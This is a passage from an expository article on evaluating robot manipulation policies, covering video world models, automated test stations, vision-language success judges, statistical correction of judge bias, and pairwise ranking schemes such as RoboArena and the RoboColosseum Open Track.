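For the best checkpoint, the world model predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the background more and the new objects most. The real results broadly agreed, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation is very uncertain because it comes from a handful of conditions for one policy, and the world model got the order of at least one pair wrong. The team also compared five checkpoints under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for backgrounds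 and distractions. Results with new objects were harder to predict, because all the checkpoints did badly and differed little. The videos helped to explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

Evaluators can also use a world model to test a policy in situations that would be dangerous to set up. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block, the generated robot touched the hand. When the instruction was to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the robot closed the lid on the scissors. The team repeated these scenarios with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. These tests confirm the dangers found with the world model, but they don't show how many it missed. To estimate that, the team would also have to recreate scenes in which the generated robot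 behaved safely.

Choromanski and colleagues mention two earlier world models, WorldGym and Ctrl-World, that researchers had used to evaluate policies on familiar tasks.

### What generated video gets wrong

Wang's world model mostly overestimated performance, while Google DeepMind's underestimated it, so an evaluator can't apply one world model's correction to another. As with physics simulators, errors can change the ranking of policies if they affect some more than others, and some errors in generated video probably do.

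In one type of error, an object appears or vanishes. In an example from the Google DeepMind study, a new object appears on the table while the gripper handles another. If a mug appeared on the shelf this way, the person scoring the video would have to decide whether to count a success, discard the rollout or judge what the policy would have done without the error. Such decisions may partly explain why the two people who scored generated surgical videos for *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* agreed less closely than judges of real rollouts usually do.

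Contact is another weak point. Choromanski and colleagues say their model still has difficulty with it, particularly when the objects are small. The model could show a grasp failing when a real one would hold, or holding when a real one would slip. The second error would raise scores, which happened on three of Wang's tasks, although Wang and colleagues don't investigate the cause. It would also help a policy with a careless grip more than one with a secure grip, so the careless policy could rank first.

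Errors also accumulate because each generated frame becomes an input for the next. A small mistake in the position of the arm can grow, much as a policy's own errors do in imitation learning. To reduce this, Wang's team added noise to the past frames during training, so the model learned to continue from imperfect images. They then gave their model and four other world models the actions from a real recording, and compared each generated video with the real one over 19 seconds. Their model's mean squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 to 0.028 for the others, some of which showed the arm in the wrong place or lost small details.

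Pixel error is only a rough guide to whether a world model is good enough for evaluation, because most of an image is background and a mug that slips from the gripper changes only a small part of it. The team also reports that the model runs stably for more than ten minutes, but a video can stay sharp for that long and still show the wrong outcome. The Google DeepMind rollouts lasted eight seconds, which is too short for many of the tasks in real-robot benchmarks. RoboColosseum, for example, allows 20 seconds just to close a laptop.

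### A robot that runs its own tests

Testing on a real robot avoids all these errors. Most of the human work is resetting the scene and marking the result, and *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates both. Its three stations use WidowX arms and together cover five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, moving a toy eggplant to a sink, moving it to a basket, and folding a cloth. Other researchers can submit policies to two of the stations over the internet.

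When a rollout ends, a vision-language model classifies the last camera image. For the drawer, the prompt is "is the drawer open? answer yes or no". The team trained this success detector on about 1,000 hand-labelled images per scene and put it into use once it was more than 95% accurate. A reset policy, usually trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. If resetting fails repeatedly or a motor won't restart, the system messages a person.

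In one 24-hour run, a station completed about 850 rollouts and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took three minutes of human work, over 99% less than the roughly 16 hours needed to do the same tests by hand. This estimate excludes the one to three hours needed to set up a new task. If setup takes three hours, the saving is about 80% on the first day and grows with each further day. The method therefore suits repeated tests of a few fixed tasks better than a single test of many.

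To check the results, the team ran each of six policies on every task 50 times under AutoEval and 50 times with people resetting the scene and scoring the rollouts. The two sets of results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015. SIMPLER matched real results much less closely on the four tasks it could simulate. Open π0, a public reproduction of π0, put the eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 real rollouts but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. OpenVLA closed the drawer 46 times in reality and twice in simulation.

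The average covers tasks with very different correlations. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation is at least 0.99 on four tasks but only 0.72 on cloth folding. Near-perfect agreement was also easy to achieve on the eggplant task, because only one of the six policies ever got the eggplant into the sink. The cloth-folding results were as follows.

| Policy | Successes in 50 rollouts, AutoEval | Successes in 50 rollouts, people |
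|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 12 |
| Open π0 | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

Open π0 ranks second under AutoEval but fourth under human evaluation. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be due to chance because the two methods scored separate rollouts. The gap of 12 against 3 has a p-value of about 0.02, but it is the largest of 30 such gaps. The two methods may also have used different criteria. People counted a success if the cloth was folded at least a quarter of the way along the diagonal, whereas the detector's prompt contains only the choice "folded or unfolded". How the detector classifies a partial fold depends on how somebody labelled the training images, and half-finished folds are probably the hardest to label consistently.

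Automatic resets can also cause scoring errors. In 50 closely examined rollouts of the sink task, AutoEval wrongly recorded three successes, all connected with failed resets. A detector that receives only the last image can't distinguish an eggplant the policy moved to the sink from one that was there from the start. Comparing the first and last images would catch this.

Running a robot day and night also wears it out. The team tested Open π0 on the drawer in nine consecutive sets of 50 rollouts. The first seven success rates stayed within about ten percentage points of each other, but after eight hours the rates fell, apparently because the motors had overheated. The stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

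### Judges for any task

Each of AutoEval's detectors is built for one question about one scene, whereas a general judge would handle any instruction and any video. In RobotArena ∞, a vision-language model ranked six policies in the same order as crowdworkers, but a judge can get a ranking right while making many mistakes on individual rollouts. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure such mistakes.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, gave 22 vision-language models 2,831 videos of robots, each with an instruction. The models had to give each video a mark from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mark $\hat r_i$ and the correct one $r_i$:

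$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

If all five marks were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The next table shows some of the results. The researchers trained RoboReward 8B and 4B to act as judges. The last column covers only the videos from RoboArena, where policies succeeded or failed naturally and people had already scored them.

| Judge | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
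|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Even the best judge is off by two thirds of a mark on average. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and current ones may do better, though newer models weren't always better in this test. GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.887, higher than GPT-5's.

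The RoboArena column is probably the better guide to how these models would judge a policy. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made their own from successful demonstrations. They cut some videos short and paired others with a new instruction that the robot had carried out only partly or not at all. GPT-5 mini helped write the instructions and checked the marks. One person then reviewed each example with GPT-5 mini's reasoning in view, and the researchers discarded any that the reviewer rejected. This process could favour GPT-5 mini, which came second, and the RoboReward models, which learned from examples made in the same way. On RoboArena, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini.

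Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they trained the 4B model without the artificial failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). The researchers conclude that RoboArena, which uses only one type of robot, doesn't teach a model to judge a wide range of robots and scenes. That may be true, but the same result would also be expected if the artificial failures mainly taught the model to recognise other artificial failures. Telling which explanation is right would require testing the model on natural failures from several other robots.

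A judge's average error also doesn't predict how well it will do in a particular laboratory. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed xArm robot.

Some of the mistakes are ones a person would rarely make. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for reasoning about robots, gave full marks to a rollout in which the gripper missed a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 out of 5 to another rollout in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey above it. Asked to describe the first video, the model identified the objects correctly but wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled, which matched the instruction better than the video.

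*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. The paper is comparing RoboReward with its own model, which is a reason for some caution. That model, also called Robometer, learned from over a million recordings, including many failures. For successful demonstrations, its training target for progress is the share of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through counts as half the task, even if the robot has spent that time approaching the mug. For failures, where nobody knows how much progress to assign, the model instead learns which of two videos shows the task done better.

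A common test of such models is whether their predicted progress rises steadily during successful videos. Robometer's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time, but a model that only tracked elapsed time would score 1. A version of Robometer that learned only from progress in successful demonstrations scored 0.93 but was far worse at telling good attempts from bad ones.

The more useful test was whether the judge put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at a task in the right order. Liang and colleagues collected 976 new videos at three institutions and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau:

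$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Robometer scored a tau of 0.64, the 4B version of RoboReward 0.50, and a method that prompts GPT-5 mini 0.19. The version of Robometer without comparisons or failures scored 0.31. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean the judge ordered 82% of pairs correctly. RoboReward gives only whole marks from 1 to 5, so it produces more ties, which earn no credit here and may account for part of its lower score.

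They also tested whether the judges could detect failures in 100 rollouts of a Franka arm, 70 of which had failed. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the judge catches. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, RoboReward 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Robometer did best on moving a banana (0.94) and worst on folding a towel (0.58). These scores are less impressive than they look because, if F1 treats failures as the thing to detect, a judge that called every rollout a failure would score about 0.82 on the whole set. Such a judge would be useless for evaluation, since it would give every policy a success rate of zero.

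### Correcting a judge that favours one policy

An evaluator needs to know two error rates that these averages combine. One is the false-negative rate $m$, the share of real successes that the detector rejects. The other is the false-positive rate $f$, the share of real failures that it passes. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the detector will on average report

$$q=p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

If both error rates are the same for policies A and B, the reported difference is

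$$q_A-q_B=(1-m-f)(p_A-p_B)$$

The detector then ranks the policies correctly on average, as long as $m+f$ is less than 1, but it understates the gap between them. With $m$ at 10% and $f$ at 20%, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as seven.

The detector's error rates can differ between policies because policies fail in different ways. Suppose policies A and B both have to put a mug on a shelf. When A fails, it often ends with the mug held just above the shelf, which the detector tends to mistake for a success, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did with the monkey. B usually fails by leaving the mug on the table, which is easy to recognize as a failure.

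| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| Successes that the detector rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Failures that the detector passes | 40% | 5% |
| Reported success rate | 65% | 56% |

Policy B is better by ten points, but the detector scores A nine points higher. If an automatic station runs each policy 1,000 times, A's false lead will be highly statistically significant.

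The evaluator can correct this by having a person mark a small random sample of each policy's recorded rollouts. For each sampled rollout, the evaluator subtracts the detector's mark from the person's, then adds the average difference to the reported success rate. Badithela and colleagues used the same method for simulators, with the simulated score in place of the detector's mark.

Suppose the person marks 100 of A's rollouts and the sample matches the rates in the table. It contains 50 successes, of which the detector rejected 5, and 50 failures, of which it passed 20. The average correction is (5 − 20) / 100, or −15 points, which brings A from 65% to 50%. B's sample contains 60 successes, of which the detector rejected 6, and 40 failures, of which it passed 2. The correction is +4 points, which brings B from 56% to 60% and correctly puts it ahead of A.

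Each policy needs its own sample. If the evaluator pooled the two samples, both policies would get the same average correction of −5.5 points, and A would still lead by nine points. For the same reason, a detector error rate measured on other policies in an earlier paper isn't enough. The sample also has to be random, because marking only the rollouts where the detector had low confidence would miss its high-confidence mistakes.

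A hundred marks per policy remove the false lead, but they aren't quite enough to establish that B is ahead. With 1,000 rollouts per policy, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to 21 points. Doubling the marks to 200 per policy narrows it to between 2 and 18. Without the detector, the person's 100 marks per policy would give an interval from −4 to 24, so the detector helps a little. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from A, for which the detector is wrong in a quarter of all rollouts. A detector that was wrong in 2% of rollouts would narrow the interval far more. Marking takes little time because the rollouts are already on video, and 100 clips of 20 seconds take about half an hour to watch.

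Errors are harder to correct when learned models replace both the robot and the judge. Choromanski and colleagues plan to have a vision-language model score the videos their world model generates. A person who checked the scores against the videos would catch the judge's mistakes but not the world model's. If a generated gripper holds a mug that a real one would drop, both the person and the judge will record a success. To correct both kinds of error, the evaluator has to run the real robot from a random sample of the same starting scenes, as Badithela and colleagues did, and have a person score those rollouts.

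## Can people rank policies by comparing them in pairs?

Scoring rollouts one at a time requires a success criterion for every task, and writing thousands of them for a generalist policy is impractical. Comparing two rollouts takes less preparation. A person who watches two policies try to cover a screwdriver with a cloth can usually tell which did better without first deciding how much of the screwdriver must be covered.

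Researchers already rank chatbots by comparing them in pairs. On the website Chatbot Arena, people send the same question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer, and the site uses these choices to rank the models. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) adapted the idea to real robots at seven universities. Each university used the DROID setup, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and one or more beside the robot, all on a table with wheels.

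### One session at the robot

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server draws them at random and sends back only the network addresses of the computers they run on, so the evaluator knows them only as A and B. The evaluator then arranges a scene, perhaps after wheeling the robot into another room, and makes up an instruction. Examples from the study include "Put the paper into the shredder" and "Flip the blue switch". Policy A runs until it finishes the task or time runs out. The evaluator then restores the scene and runs policy B.

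Afterwards, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 for the furthest point it reached, says which policy they prefer, and explains why in writing. Evaluators decided for themselves what makes one attempt better than another.

The starting conditions have to match only within a pair. Two laboratories don't need the same mug or the same lamp, because each compares policy A with policy B using its own. Evaluators can also keep making up harder tasks as policies improve.

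Hiding the policies' names matters because some evaluators had a stake in the result. Pertsch, for example, ran evaluations and had helped develop FAST, a way of encoding robot actions that several of the tested policies use. But evaluators could still see how each policy behaved. One policy with a simpler encoding often didn't move at all, and an experienced evaluator might have recognised it from that.

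Developers run their policies on their own servers, so a group without a robot can still submit a policy. A trained evaluator first tries each new policy on a few tasks, ready to intervene if it does something dangerous. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have one of their own policies evaluated in one comparison.

### From choices to a ranking

The obvious way to rank the policies is by the share of comparisons each one wins. But a policy can win often because it happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each policy $i$ one ability number, $\theta_i$, and assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

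$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two policies with equal abilities each have a 50% chance of winning, and a policy with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance. The model also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 1.5 to 1, A should beat C at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time.

Real results rarely fit this exactly. In the following invented example, each pair of policies met 20 times.

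| Pair | Result | Observed share for the first policy | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15–5 | 75% | 70% |
| B against C | 12–8 | 60% | 55% |
| A against C | 14–6 | 70% | 75% |

A did worse against C than the other two results would suggest. The usual way to fit the model is to choose the abilities that make the observed results most probable, which here are 1.08 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C. Only differences between abilities matter, so one policy's ability can be fixed at zero. With these abilities, each policy's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 29 for A, 17 for B and 14 for C.

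Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula but update the two abilities after every result:

$$\theta_A\leftarrow\theta_A+K\big(y-\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's ability moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. This update is convenient when results arrive one at a time, but the final ratings depend on the order of the results.

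### When tasks differ in difficulty

Bradley-Terry treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but RoboArena's evaluators choose a new task each time. This mismatch causes two problems.

One problem with comparing policies in pairs is that some tasks don't help tell them apart. Suppose policy A would beat policy B in 80% of comparisons on tasks of medium difficulty. On a task that neither policy can do, an evaluator who has to pick one will choose almost at random. If half the tasks are like this, A wins only 65% overall, and its estimated lead in ability, measured in log-odds, shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The order of the policies stays the same if every pair gets the same share of these tasks, but in a small study some pairs will get more of them than others.

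The difference in ability between two policies can also change from task to task, which a single number for each policy can't express. For example, A may be better with rigid objects and B with cloth.

Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model by sorting comparisons into $T$ groups of tasks, which they call buckets:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\;\big(1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big)$$

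Bucket $t$ has difficulty $\tau_t$ and contains a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons. As before, $\theta_A$ is A's general ability, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is how much better or worse A does in bucket $t$ than that ability would suggest. The first $\sigma$ is the chance that A can do the task, and the factor after it is the chance that B can't. Their product is the chance that only A succeeds, and the sum averages this over the buckets.

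For example, let A have an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0. Half the comparisons fall in an easy bucket with difficulty −1 and half in a hard bucket with difficulty 2. B has an offset of 1.5 in the hard bucket, and all other offsets are zero.

| | Easy bucket | Hard bucket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| B succeeds | 73% | 38% | 55% |
| Only A succeeds | 24% | 17% | 20% |
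| Only B succeeds | 9% | 28% | 18% |

The plain Bradley-Terry model would give A and B nearly equal scores. The extended model can in principle show that A is better at the easy tasks and B at the hard ones.

Difficulty alone turns out to be less of a problem than it seems. If the offsets are all zero, then in any bucket

$$\frac{P(\text{only A succeeds})}{P(\text{only B succeeds})}=\frac{\sigma(\theta_A-\tau)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta_B-\tau)\big)}{\sigma(\theta_B-\tau)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta_A-\tau)\big)}=e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

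The difficulty $\tau$ cancels, so a harder task changes how often exactly one policy succeeds, but not the odds of which one it is. If evaluators called a tie whenever both policies failed or both succeeded, plain Bradley-Terry could recover the right gap from the remaining comparisons. It goes wrong when evaluators have to choose between two equally bad attempts, or when policies are good at different tasks.

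The comparisons aren't labelled by bucket, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each comparison is to belong to each bucket and re-estimating the abilities, difficulties and offsets. Then it ranks the policies by $\theta$. The study used 60 buckets, so with seven policies the model has about 550 adjustable numbers, and there were only 612 comparisons. A penalty pulls the offsets towards zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. But the procedure infers each comparison's bucket only from the two policies compared and the result, so individual buckets probably mean little.

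The version in the paper's appendix also allows ties, but its formula gives probabilities that add up to less than 100%. If both policies can do 90% of the tasks in a bucket, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie add up to only 27% at the initial setting for ties. The method may still produce good rankings, but only testing can show whether it does.

### RoboArena against a conventional evaluation

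The pool contained all seven public policies that the team knew to work with the DROID setup in new places. Two build on π0, and five build on PaliGemma, a vision-language model, each with a different way of encoding actions. Evaluators ran 612 comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, which made 4,284 rollouts in all. The team averaged each policy's progress scores over all tasks and called the resulting order the oracle ranking. The policy π0-FAST-DROID came first.

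They then checked how closely less demanding methods matched the oracle. The conventional method was an earlier evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The other methods used only the results from the two policies in each of the 612 comparisons.

| Method | Pearson correlation with the oracle | MMRV (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 17 tasks | 0.69 | 13 |
| Preferences, Elo | 0.90 | 5.7 |
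| Preferences, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Preferences, task-aware model | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Average progress score | 0.98 | 1.1 |

About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. With the same number of rollouts, the conventional evaluation matched the oracle much less closely.

However, the oracle favours RoboArena's methods. It averages scores that the same evaluators gave on the same tasks in the same sessions, and the pairwise methods also used 1,224 of its 4,284 rollouts. The conventional evaluation used different tasks and had none of this overlap. If the team had built the oracle from thousands of rollouts on the 17 fixed tasks, the conventional method would probably have done better than the pairwise ones.

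The test does show that results on 17 fixed tasks poorly predict how policies do on the tasks these evaluators invent. This matters because people who use a generalist policy will invent tasks too. A fairer test of the ranking itself would use comparisons from some of the universities to predict an oracle built from the other universities' tasks.

The last row of the table shows that the preferences weren't essential. Averaging the progress scores alone matched the oracle at least as well as the task-aware model did. The oracle itself consists of progress scores, so the comparison favors this method the most. Still, most of the gain over the conventional evaluation seems to come from having hundreds of different tasks and scenes, which is also how Atreya and colleagues explain it.

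These correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only seven policies. A rough 95% interval for the conventional method's 0.69 runs from −0.13 to 0.95, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is almost no evidence about whether the task-aware model is worth its extra complexity.

Other researchers now use RoboArena's ranking as the real-world reference for testing their own methods. Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab's results with it for four policies. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* ran eight policies inside a video generator, used a vision-language model to score the results, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The agreement is impressive, but if RoboArena has two policies in the wrong order, a method that reproduces the error will get credit for it.

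### What a preference adds to a score

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred the policy with the lower score or gave both policies the same score and still preferred one.

The evaluators' written reasons describe differences that the scores missed. In one session, both policies finished the task, but one dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both closed a drawer most of the way, and the evaluator preferred the one that hadn't been distracted by plastic food. In a third, both took an object out of a bowl, which earned full marks, and the evaluator preferred the one that set it down on the table beside the bowl because this seemed more natural. A rubric could cover retries and distractions if its author anticipated them, but it's harder to imagine one that covers every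 way a robot's behaviour can look odd.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a preference doesn't record how much better one policy was. A policy gets one win whether it was slightly smoother or succeeded where the other failed. Suppose P and Q attempt ten tasks. Both succeed on seven, and Q is a little quicker each time. Only P succeeds on the other three. Evaluators who prefer the quicker robot when both succeed will give Q a 7–3 victory, even though P completed all ten tasks to Q's seven and is the better choice for someone who needs them done.

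Evaluators can also disagree about what they like, as the annotators in *R2S-Eval* sometimes did. In RoboArena one person judges each comparison, so the data don't show whether a preference reflects that person's taste or a difference between the policies. With many evaluators and random assignment of policies, differences in taste partly average out, but if most evaluators prefer quick movements, policies that move quickly will rank higher. Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing rankings by preference and by progress side by side.

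### The RoboColosseum Open Track

RoboColosseum has a Fine-tune Track, which tests policies on fixed tasks after extra training, and an Open Track, which works much like RoboArena on a larger scale. As in RoboArena, the evaluator makes up a task and runs two unnamed models on it from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator can also declare a tie, and rates the task's difficulty from 1 to 10. From 17 September to 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 Open Track comparisons, each on its own task, at 124 sites. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators and ran its robots in places such as offices, homes, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

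Five of the eight models are the VLAs from the Fine-tune Track, here trained on general data for each robot but not on the specific tasks. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, are general AI models not built to control robots. They controlled the SO-101, the Franka arm and the pair of YAM arms.

A general model controls the robot through a loop of messages. It receives the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, and replies with one command. The command can be a new target position for the joints, a statement that the task is complete, or a decision to give up. With each movement, the model must include a short note describing the scene and the reason for the movement. Software checks the target against the robot's limits and moves the arm there, and then the model receives new images. The model can reply at most 30 times per attempt, and its report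 that the task is complete never counts as a success.

The general models did surprisingly well. On the Franka arm, GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating of all eight, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two robots. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model made more progress 394 times and the VLA 265 times, with 242 ties. The general models led by an average of 5.3 percentage points of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 led by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, but Grok 4.7 trailed the VLAs by 7.5.

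Evaluators in these comparisons could probably tell which kind of model was running. A general model must wait for a reply over the internet before each movement, so the arm moves far less often than under a VLA. An evaluator who dislikes waiting might mark a general model down even if it does the job. A preference ranking would include that dislike, which is one reason to look at successes instead.

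Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, including stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and none of the eight models succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category. Evaluators also rated the tasks for difficulty, and 30.7% of attempts succeeded on tasks rated 1 to 4, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

### Rating by success instead of preference

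The Open Track's main ranking uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where it rates pupils and exam questions together. Here, policies take the place of pupils and tasks take the place of questions. Policy $p$ has ability $\theta_p$, task $t$ has difficulty $\beta_t$, and

$$P(p\text{ succeeds at }t)=\sigma(\theta_p-\beta_t)$$

A policy with ability 0 succeeds 73% of the time at a task of difficulty −1 and 5% of the time at a task of difficulty 3.

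The ranking uses only whether each of the two attempts succeeded, not the preference labels. If both policies succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. A model of wins and losses couldn't distinguish these cases because it would count both as ties.

Two outcomes aren't much evidence about a task's difficulty, though, and each task appears only once. Two failures could mean that the task was hard or that both policies are weak. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the evaluator's difficulty rating as a starting estimate. For a task with rating $k$,

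$$\beta_t\sim\text{Normal}(\mu_k,\,\omega^2),\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_{10}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the typical difficulty of tasks with that rating and $\omega$ is how much they vary. The model learns the values of $\mu_k$ from the results, along with all the abilities. Evaluators therefore only have to put tasks in roughly the right order, and don't have to know how much harder an 8 is than a 7. The outcomes can also move an individual task away from its starting estimate. If both policies succeed at a task with a rating of 8, the model concludes that the task was probably easier than most 8s and that both policies are somewhat better than it had assumed.

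The leaderboard converts the estimated ability $s_p$ to a scale that looks like a chess rating:

$$R_p=1500+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,s_p$$

A 100-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 1.78. If the weaker policy succeeds at a task 50% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 64% of the time. If the weaker one succeeds 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 16.5% of the time.

The difficulty ratings may also be biased, because evaluators seem to give them together with the scores, after watching both attempts. A person who has just seen two robots fail to unplug a cable may rate that task as harder than they would have beforehand. This would exaggerate how steeply success falls with difficulty and make it harder to tell a hard task from two weak policies. Asking for the rating before the first attempt would avoid this bias.

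Counting only successes also makes little use of most of the data when successes are rare. If two policies each succeed independently in 10% of attempts, exactly one succeeds in only 18% of comparisons. The other 82% affect the ranking only indirectly, through the difficulty ratings. Progress, however, differed in 73% of the 901 comparisons between general models and VLAs. A rating based on success has a clear meaning because it measures task completion, but the order of the models depends heavily on a minority of comparisons.

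### Choosing which pairs to run

If two policies have met 200 times and one nearly always wins, another meeting will teach the evaluator very little. After an initial round, the RoboColosseum server therefore favours pairs whose next comparison should reduce uncertainty the most, a method it takes from Chatbot Arena and calls active matchmaking. If a pair $a$ has met $n_a$ times and $\hat\Sigma_{aa}$ is the estimated variance for that pair, the chance of choosing it is proportional to

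$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a+1}}$$

This is how much one more comparison should shrink the standard error. If the variances are equal, a pair that has been compared 10 times is about 30 times as likely to be chosen next as one compared 100 times.

Nguyen and colleagues compared active matchmaking with choosing pairs uniformly. They measured the share of model pairs that each method's ranking put in the same order as the ranking from all the data. Active matchmaking reached about 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed about 1,000. The advantage shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so active matchmaking helps most when robot time allows only a few hundred comparisons.

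Agreement with the full ranking has to reach 100% once a sample includes all the data, so it measures how quickly the ranking stabilizes, not whether it is correct. Rankings from random samples of about 4,755 comparisons, 83% of the total, on average ordered 95% of model pairs the same way as the full ranking. Eight models form 28 pairs, so between one and two pairs on average were still in a different order. Some of the models are probably too close to separate even with all 5,699 comparisons.

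Another of their tests is more informative because it compares rankings that share no data. For each robot, they repeatedly split the sites into two random halves, ranked the models separately in each half and compared the two rankings.

| Robot | Pairs of models in the same order in both halves | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Franka | about 85% | 0.82 |
| Pair of YAM arms | about 85% | 0.82 |
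| SO-101 | 59% | 0.30 |

Coin flips would put 50% of pairs in the same order, so the SO-101 result is only a little better than chance. Half of the SO-101 sites evidently aren't enough to rank the models. The full set should do better because it has about twice as much data, but Claude Opus 5.5's lead on that robot still calls for some caution. For the other two robots, the ranking doesn't depend much on which sites took part. This is better evidence of reliability than RoboArena's oracle, but both halves use the same protocol and the same kind of operator, so any bias from these would appear in both.

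### What a high rank leaves open

A ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use. In the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number to every policy's ability doesn't change the predicted win rates, so the results would look the same if all the policies were much better or much worse. Suppose one policy succeeds in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. Among the comparisons where only one of them succeeds, the first wins about twice as often as the second. In such comparisons, a policy that succeeds in 67% of attempts would also win about twice as often as one that succeeds in 50%. The gap in ability is about the same in both pairs, but only the second pair includes a policy that might be good enough to use.

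In the Open Track, MolmoAct2 was the best of the five VLAs in all six task categories, with an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average opponent (counting a tie as half a win), but it completed between 6% and 13% of the tasks. Anyone deciding whether to use it needs the completion rate, which comes from scoring each attempt on its own.

A ranking also doesn't explain why a policy won, because the base model, the training data and the action encoding all differ between most pairs of policies. But the five PaliGemma policies in RoboArena differ mainly in how they encode actions, so their order is some evidence about encodings. The results for the two policies based on π0 are consistent with this evidence, since the version with the FAST encoding came first in the oracle ranking and the other came sixth.

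Nobody has time to go through all the videos and written reasons, so Atreya and colleagues had one AI model sort the tasks into types. Its labels matched a human expert's for about 95% of 448 tasks. Another AI model then wrote a report on each policy, with references to particular videos. According to the report on π0-FAST-DROID, the policy is good at picking things up and sorting them by colour, worse than its rivals at opening and closing things, and prone to freezing after a first mistake. It also moved when told to do "absolutely nothing". The win rates broadly support the comparisons with other policies. In sorting tasks, for instance, π0-FAST-DROID won 67 percentage points more often than the other policies did. Developers can use a report like this to decide where to look, but they still need an experiment to find the cause of a failure.

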